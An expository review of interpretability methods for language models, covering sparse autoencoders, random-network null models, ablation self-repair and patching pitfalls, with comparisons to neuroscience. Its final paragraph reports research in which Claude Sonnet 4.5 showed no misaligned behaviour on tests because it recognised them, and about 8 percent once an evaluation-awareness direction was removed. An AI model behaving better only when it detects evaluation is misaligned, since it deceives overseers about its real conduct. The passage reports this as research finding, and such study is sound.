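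The results from temporary silencing and from tests after recovery together suggest that normal singing needs the region's input but that the region isn't the only possible source of the song. Using only temporary silencing might lead a researcher to conclude that the region generates the song, and testing birds only after recovery might suggest that it has no role. Recovery doesn't prove that the region contributed nothing specific, because other circuits may have taken over its function.

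The effect of silencing also depends on how many regions are silenced. Li and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neural activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicted the coming movement. This activity recovered rapidly after the experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended.

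The first result alone might suggest that each hemisphere contains an attractor that restores its own activity. The second shows that the recovery depended on the other hemisphere. A simple rule reproduces the pattern. If each hemisphere takes on the larger of the two activity levels at every step, levels of 0 and 1 become 1 and 1, while 0 and 0 stay at 0. Hu and colleagues describe the hemispheres as partly redundant modules, either of which can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. (Language models can also compensate in part when researchers remove some of their components.)

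The same kind of experiment could help locate the source of the persistent activity in the hypothalamus. Researchers could repeat the light pulses while silencing a connected region. If the effects of the pulses still added up, the persistence would not depend on that region. If they stopped adding up, the region might be part of the loop, or might only supply background input that the hypothalamus needs to work.

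## Sparse autoencoders in language models

Language models are in some ways ideal subjects for decomposition, because researchers can record every unit without noise, on as much text as they like, and change any unit at will. Single units are still hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things, much as prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity do. Researchers often address this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to represent the model's internal activity using a few entries from a large dictionary.

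*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces sparse autoencoders (SAEs) back to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of photographs. Engineers later built sparsity into small neural networks, and in 2021 Olshausen and three colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Two groups popularised SAEs for language models in 2023, and others soon scaled them up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies.

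### More features than dimensions

The main reason to expect SAEs to work is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activity has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activity space that is taken to stand for one concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

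where x is the activity at one token, with n numbers, and the fs are feature directions. There are far more features than dimensions (m is much larger than n), but almost all the strengths a are zero at any one token.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three features, which stand for French, law and football. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Direction |
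|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) |
| law | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| football | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If a text has a French strength of 2 and no other features, the activity is (2, 0). If all three features have the same strength, they cancel and the activity is (0, 0), as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. In thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, so features interfere much less.

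PCA and standard ICA can't recover these three directions, because in two dimensions each returns at most two components. A sparse dictionary can have more entries than dimensions, as in Olshausen and Field's later work on the visual cortex.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activity x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild x from a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

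z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

W, b and c are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the original design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. These are the same two kinds of term as in Olshausen and Field's objective. The main difference is that their algorithm let the strengths settle separately for each image, while an SAE's encoder computes them in one step. This is much faster, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that it can leave the strengths less accurate.

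Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above and also uses them as its encoder weights, with no offsets. For the activity (2, 0), the matches with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so ReLU gives the strengths (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. The strengths (3, 1, 1) would give the same reconstruction, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. But with λ = 0.1, their penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for (2, 0, 0), so training favours the sparser description.

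The penalty makes SAEs of this kind underestimate strengths. For example, lowering the French strength from 2 to 1.95 slightly reduces the total loss. Overlap causes another error. If French and law are both active with a strength of 1, this encoder finds the right two features but gives each a strength of only 0.5.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths for each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit on average over many tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. The analyst still has to choose the dictionary size and how many features may be active. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, 32 times the number of the layer's dimensions, with 80 to 320 features active at once.

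Whether a sparse autoencoder works at all can depend on its sparsity setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4 percent of the true features with k set to 20, but only 23.4 percent with k set to 50.

### Readable features that change behaviour

The best argument for SAEs is that many of their features make sense to people. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later ones found features for individual chemical elements. Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most. They then test whether a model given only the description can predict where the feature will be active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) examined 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a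 million, and 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of this kind.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. They change its strength from z to z′ and add the difference to the model's activity:

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

This does not change the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error cannot account for the effect. It is also a cleaner perturbation than the one in the leech experiment, because it changes a whole component and nothing else.

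Such edits can change what a model does. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list several successes. One group used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier. Another used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches), and this worked better than other methods when labelled examples were scarce. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each of these studies examined a single case and some used weak comparisons.

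Readable descriptions and successful edits are good evidence that the directions carry information and can influence the output. On the strong reading, these features are also the variables with which the model computes.

### Blue squares and Einstein

If SAEs found the model's own variables, the features in dictionaries of different sizes should be consistent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are complete, meaning none are missing, and atomic, meaning none can be divided further. They mainly used eight SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

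In one test of completeness, features from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it because they captured something the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. When that feature was active, squared error was 0.59 higher than usual for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

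A larger dictionary can merge features as well as add missing ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small SAE could learn these six features and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one could learn all nine combinations and use a single "blue square" feature. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the separate features and √2, or about 1.41, for the merged one. Training therefore favours the merged feature even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

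Leask and colleagues looked for such merging by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The meta-SAE described 49,152 features using 2,304 more general ones, about four at a time. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the right feature out of five. It succeeded 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

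This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are not atomic, but their parts may not be atomic either, because the meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse descriptions and could merge separate parts into one. The meta-SAE also left about 45 percent of the variance in the directions unexplained. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether atomic units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

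### Different random starts

Like most ICA algorithms, an SAE starts from random numbers and can settle on different answers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random start. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

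For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30 percent of them. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were very specific, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that a researcher would have found convincing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. This conclusion is close to the weak reading of components in the brain.

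In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to features that fail to reappear from one SAE to another. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other 95 dictionaries. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of them and unstable if it did so in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

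Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. Unstable features also had less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them hardly changed the predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often.

The individual features changed from run to run, but they spanned nearly the same space. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in random directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane had only about a 25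 percent chance of reappearing in another run.

This is the re-mixing problem from the two-neuron table, confined to part of the activity space. The subspace is again the safer finding, but it rules out much less than the plane in the artificial data does, because the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively spanned about 60 percent of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that re-mixing may not explain every unstable feature.

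More training doesn't solve the problem. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE matters more, as their results for GPT-2 show:

| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
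| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The original design is the most stable but reconstructs the activity less well. Gerasimov and colleagues made SAEs more stable, with almost no loss of reconstruction, by pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly retraining. This method resembles ICASSO and has the same limit, since the merged "blue square" would reappear in every run if the penalty always favoured it.

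### Readable features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so it makes a good null model for SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. A third version was the model as it was before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

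To score interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, describe 100 features from each SAE. The same model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In many cases, the SAEs also reconstructed the activity of trained and random models about equally well. The gap in interpretability between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

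Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and a random network preserves this. If the input is x = Dz, with sparse strengths z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths are as sparse as before. The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word embeddings through a small random network, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

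The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this using entropy, which is 0 bits if a feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a few. One feature in a random model responded to the word "small", but its description, "adjectives describing size", made it sound far more general.

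High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, because the noise control had high entropy too. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

Stability across training runs may be a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared from run to run, although many of the feature descriptions still scored well.

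Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one baseline they froze the dictionary at its random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder weights. In a third, the soft-frozen baseline, each dictionary direction could move only slightly from its random start. For Gemma 2 2B, the baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
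|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are strong evidence against relying on the four measures, but weaker evidence that ordinary SAE features are meaningless. Each baseline still trains part of the SAE, and an encoder can learn useful patterns even with a random dictionary. The soft-frozen directions also only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to them.

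Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only three of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent, and three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. Heap and colleagues had found near-perfect recovery in an easier case, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and a well-chosen penalty. SAEs can therefore find true features, but good reconstruction alone doesn't establish that they have found them.

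### False discoveries and missed cases

Testing tens of thousands of dictionary features is likely to produce false discoveries. If none of 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, about 1,600 would still correlate with it at the 5 percent significance level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies that keep the features' covariances but add no information about the label. They play the same role as surrogate data.

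Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from an SAE trained on Pythia 70M and recorded their strengths on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then had to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative, using the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature unrelated to sentiment is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. The test selects features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

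(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The knockoff test selected 129 of the 512 features, of which no more than about 10 percent should be false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlations, because the test only measured relevance to sentiment. A feature for legal citations could be real without helping to classify film reviews. The limit on false discoveries also assumes that the knockoffs reproduce the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, although SAE strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero.

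A feature can also miss cases it seems to cover. Its description is based on passages that activate it, so the description doesn't show where the feature fails to respond. Tian and colleagues measured these failures by having a language model write ten new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then counting how many activated it. Of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the generated passages.

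Only 6 percent of the readable features did this badly, but the true share could be higher because Tian and colleagues excluded 79 percent of the features they sampled, which were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature suppresses a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature activates instead, which lets the SAE use one feature rather than two.

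Missed cases matter most when someone uses a feature to detect a problem. If a feature for harmful requests activates on only some of them, the feature's failure to activate is poor evidence that a request is harmless.

### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from the model's activity. They collected 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and used activity from Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes trained on the original activity with probes trained on up to 128 SAE features, chosen because they differed most between the two classes.

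Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would improve the test results of a researcher who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline instead would have favoured the SAEs. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the results would have been slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. SAE probes gave no average improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong.

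Probes built on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single feature scored 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on their French translations. The feature responded mainly to the English words.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks when both used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use every token. That figure fell to 8.7 percent once the baseline could also combine information from every token, using a learned weighting.

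This is strong evidence about probing, where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that probing is an imperfect test of SAEs in general, because even a perfect list of the model's features might improve a probe only slightly.

Simple methods have also done better than SAEs in a recent comparison of steering, which means controlling what a model writes. Lamsiyah and colleagues used a test called CLaS-Bench to compare ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The simple method takes the average activity for the chosen language, subtracts the average for other text and adds the difference to the model's activity. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same procedure applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

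ICA has also returned as a competitor to SAEs. *ICA Lens* (2026) points out that a standard set of SAE benchmarks used PCA as its main classical baseline and did not systematically test ICA. The paper applies ICA to three language models and finds interpretable directions without training a new dictionary.

### The debate in late 2026

SAEs are still widely used. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says that they often yield meaningful features but that their efficacy "remains debated". Hu and colleagues call the features "underdetermined" as mechanisms, because the same activity can be decomposed in other ways.

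Some defenders of SAEs dispute the negative results directly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, and other researchers have argued that success depends on selecting the right features. Lamsiyah and colleagues think many of the disagreements arise because studies use different tasks and baselines. One study with a positive result for SAE classifiers, for example, compared them only with probes that used the last token. A feature that helps with one task can even hinder another. Information about a text's language helps control the output language but hinders a search for documents with the same meaning in any language.

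In another defence of SAEs, Peng and colleagues accepted in 2025 that simple probes are better for known concepts but argued that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues' own work contains two examples. One SAE feature did not match the labels in a well-known grammar data set, and many of the sentences labelled as correct turned out to be ungrammatical. Another feature seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's but responded mainly to punctuation, which revealed that the ChatGPT texts in the data more often ended with a full stop. Ordinary probes could detect both problems too, but the researchers first noticed them through SAE features.

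## Random networks and interventions as tests of interpretability claims

Heap and colleagues' discovery of readable features in random transformers has a well-known precedent in brain imaging. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an fMRI scan of a dead fish. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the task.

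A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. At a threshold of P < 0.001, about 130 voxels would appear active by chance. The usual remedy is a multiple-comparison correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a 5 percent threshold becomes about 0.0000004. According to Bennett and colleagues, investigators often did not correct for multiple comparisons.

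### A random network that seems to judge films

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early transformer from Google. The experimenters gave the network random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activity over each sentence. They applied PCA and tested whether each component correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some components passed the 5 percent significance threshold, although the network had not been trained. A simple probe trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

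The correlations were computed without correcting for multiple comparisons, the same error as in the dead salmon fMRI study. The experimenters left out the correction on purpose. Each correlation was weak, and they did not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

Nothing in a dead brain depends on the photographs, so every voxel that appeared active was noise. A probe on a random network can succeed for a different reason. The network still transforms its input, so its activity for "dreadful" differs from its activity for "wonderful". A probe that detects this difference has picked up real information, and more data would only strengthen the result, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes the sentiment.

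The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the sample, the random start or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a linear method has to describe a curved surface.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
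- **Mismatch.** The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by treating a successful probe as evidence that the network computes what the probe detects.

A multiple-comparison correction removes only one form of estimation error. It can't remove a mismatch, because the measured effect is real.

### Testing against random networks

To detect such mismatches, the paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on B networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

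p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The random networks play the same role as surrogate data for brain recordings. The experimenters tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | What was random in the comparison | Result |
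|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all weights | every layer beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks |
| Parts of speech | BERT | all weights | only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | all layers after the embeddings | the final layers were significantly better |

Random networks do well on parts of speech because even a random embedding gives each word its own vector, and a word like "the" nearly always has the same part of speech. In the geography test, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered the R² only to about 0.38, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Much of the "map" in the later layers was therefore already present at the input.

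BERT may still compute sentiment despite the result of the sentiment test. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the test may have been too weak to confirm that advantage. The paper notes that 20 random networks are enough to reach the 5 percent level, but this holds only for a single test. A researcher who tested all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction would need a p-value of 0.05/12 or less, which requires at least 239 random networks.

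The kind of randomness also has to suit the claim. Randomly rotating a layer's activity removes any special role of individual neurons, so it is a good null model for claims about neurons. It cannot test claims about linear probes, because a probe retrained on the rotated activity would be exactly as accurate as before.

### Self-repair after ablation

Researchers can test whether a network uses one of its parts by removing that part and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablation can badly underestimate a part's contribution. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

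The researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from a different prompt. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

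The later layers had compensated for the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the preferred token's score by more than usual, and other layers that normally lower the score lowered it by less. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the score, a later one adds 1 and another subtracts 2, for a total of 3. After the first layer is removed, the second adds 3 and the third subtracts only 1. The total falls from 3 to 2, so someone relying on the ablation would estimate the first layer's contribution as 1 instead of 4.

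Dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages backups, can't explain the self-repair because this model was trained without it. Hu and colleagues, citing Rushing and Nanda, point out that the amount of self-repair also varies between inputs. An average over many prompts can therefore hide it.

Zebra finches needed time to recover after lesions, but the model compensates within a single run. A researcher can still measure the direct effect alone by holding the model's later layers at their original values, which no experimenter can do in a brain.

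### Two explanations that pass the same test

Redundant parts cause a related problem even if nothing compensates. The Dead Salmons paper gives the example of a network with an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. A circuit containing only A passes this test, and so does one containing only B. These two explanations are incompatible because each implies that the other unit doesn't matter. The next table adds a second test, in which the researcher forces one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

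| Proposed circuit | Output for inputs 0 and 1 | Predicted output with A forced to 1 | Predicted output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Real network** | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units passes every test. Choosing the simplest explanation would have ruled out this circuit for being larger, and would have left no way to choose between A and B, which are interchangeable. Ablating one unit at a time would never change the output, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither unit matters. Silencing one hemisphere of the mouse's premotor cortex was inconclusive for the same reason.

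Forcing A to a value it would have had on another input is called an interchange intervention. It gives a clear answer here because we already knew which units to force. In a large network, the backup may operate only on some inputs, and finding interventions that separate the pathways is an unsolved problem. Interchange interventions can also mislead if the researcher is free to match an explanation to the network's activity in very flexible ways. The paper cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations even in random networks.

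### Patching a pathway the model does not use

Patching replaces part of a model's activity on one input with the corresponding activity on another. The Dead Salmons paper cites Makelov and colleagues (2023), who found that patching a subspace can change behaviour by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, u and v. The first, u, is −1 for English text and 1 for French, but no later layer uses it. Although v is 0 for all ordinary text, any increase in it would push the model towards writing French. The model tracks the language somewhere else.

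A researcher now patches the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a French text into an English one. The English activity is (−1, 0) and the French activity is (1, 0). Their positions along this direction differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). This raises v from 0 to 1, so the model switches to French. The direction combines the first number, which no later layer reads, with v, which never changes without a patch, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the switch that this direction stores the language the model uses.

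Patching u and v separately would reveal the problem, because neither patch has any effect. Checking whether (0, 1) occurs on real text would also reveal it, because it never does. The second check is easier to apply in a large model, where nobody knows in advance how to split a direction into its parts.

### Principles drawn from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues compare the history of neuroscience with that of interpretability and derive five principles, preceded by a general warning about measurement.

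| Principle | What a researcher would do |
|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on how one measures | repeat the analysis with other methods and metrics |
| 1. The object of explanation is a hypothesis | compare single neurons, features, circuits and whole populations |
| 2. Represented information may not be used | change the information and see whether later computations change |
| 3. Causal relevance is not a causal role | predict which effects an intervention should have and what it should leave alone |
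| 4. Roles are not yet an organisation | perturb parts separately and together |
| 5. Some levels are more stable than others | compare training runs, tasks and model sizes, then reconsider the object |

The warning about measurement is sound but too general to change much by itself. The second principle is familiar to anyone who has used probes, but good evidence supports it. For instance, researchers studying human vision can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

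The third principle would change practice the most, because researchers are tempted to stop once an ablation has changed the behaviour. Suppose a researcher thinks an attention head passes on which country a text is about. If ablating the head makes the model fail to name France's capital, the head might carry that information, or it might supply a steady background signal that later layers need, like the silenced song region in zebra finches. To tell these apart, the researcher can replace the head's output with its output from a text about Italy. The answer should change from Paris to Rome if the head carries the country, but stay Paris if it supplies only background.

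Applying the fourth principle would have revealed the redundancy in the network with two copies. The fifth explains why an investigation can continue when SAE features are unstable, since the subspaces they span can be reproducible. Hu and colleagues also cite work on language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training while the components implementing it changed.

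The first principle bears on a current dispute over whether single neurons can be interpreted. Most work on SAEs assumes that they are the wrong unit to study because they mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this assumption came from poor tools and flaws in early networks. A 2023 automated study found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

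Cammarata cautions that these numbers depend on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes. As with SAE features, a readable description is weak evidence of a neuron's function. A good test would be to compare the neurons with randomly rotated directions in the same activity. If the neurons are the network's building blocks, they should be much easier to describe than the rotated directions.

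The support for the five principles comes from past examples like these, so it is unclear how often following them would prevent a mistake.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

Several of the worst problems in neuroscience have no counterpart in artificial networks. Researchers can record every unit without noise, so the number of dimensions they find doesn't depend on which neurons an electrode reached, and they don't need to average over trials. They also know every input, so no unmeasured signal could explain their results, as one could for a slow decay in the hypothalamus. They can build a null model in moments by randomising a network's weights, which is impossible with the synapses of an otherwise normal mouse brain.

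Researchers can also retrain small models from new random starts, but the largest models are too expensive to retrain many times. Retraining shows which structures training reliably produces, which is useful for finding general laws. It is less useful for judging one particular model, because a structure that appears in no other run may still affect what that model does.

Complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of it. We knew everything about the network with two copies, and two wrong circuits still passed the first test. Complete access also doesn't settle which inputs to study. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe how this matters when researchers try to read a model's weights like a computer program. Once researchers have split a model's activity into features, they can calculate how strongly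 each feature would influence any other. But features share a limited number of dimensions, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which suggests a function that the model never performs on real text.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues therefore judge a weight by how much it affects the output and whether that effect improves or worsens the model's predictions. Both measures depend on the text chosen. A weight that does nothing on ordinary text might matter on a rare or deliberately hostile prompt, which is often the kind people worry about most. Neuroscientists have the same problem when a simple task limits the number of dimensions of neural activity they can observe.

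### Explanations that need only predict and control

If several explanations fit, one response is to judge them by usefulness rather than truth, as the Dead Salmons paper does. Researchers can choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, which explanations do best is a matter of fact, and if several tie, the researchers should report them all.

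Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position from experience. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made slow progress because it measured success mainly by sparsity and reconstruction error. It learned more by testing predictions, such as that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text. Most of these predictions proved false. The team now recommends measuring progress on a concrete task that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

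Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero on Anthropic's existing tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This result was useful and didn't require a full account of the model, and SAEs did no better than the simpler method. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would test whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

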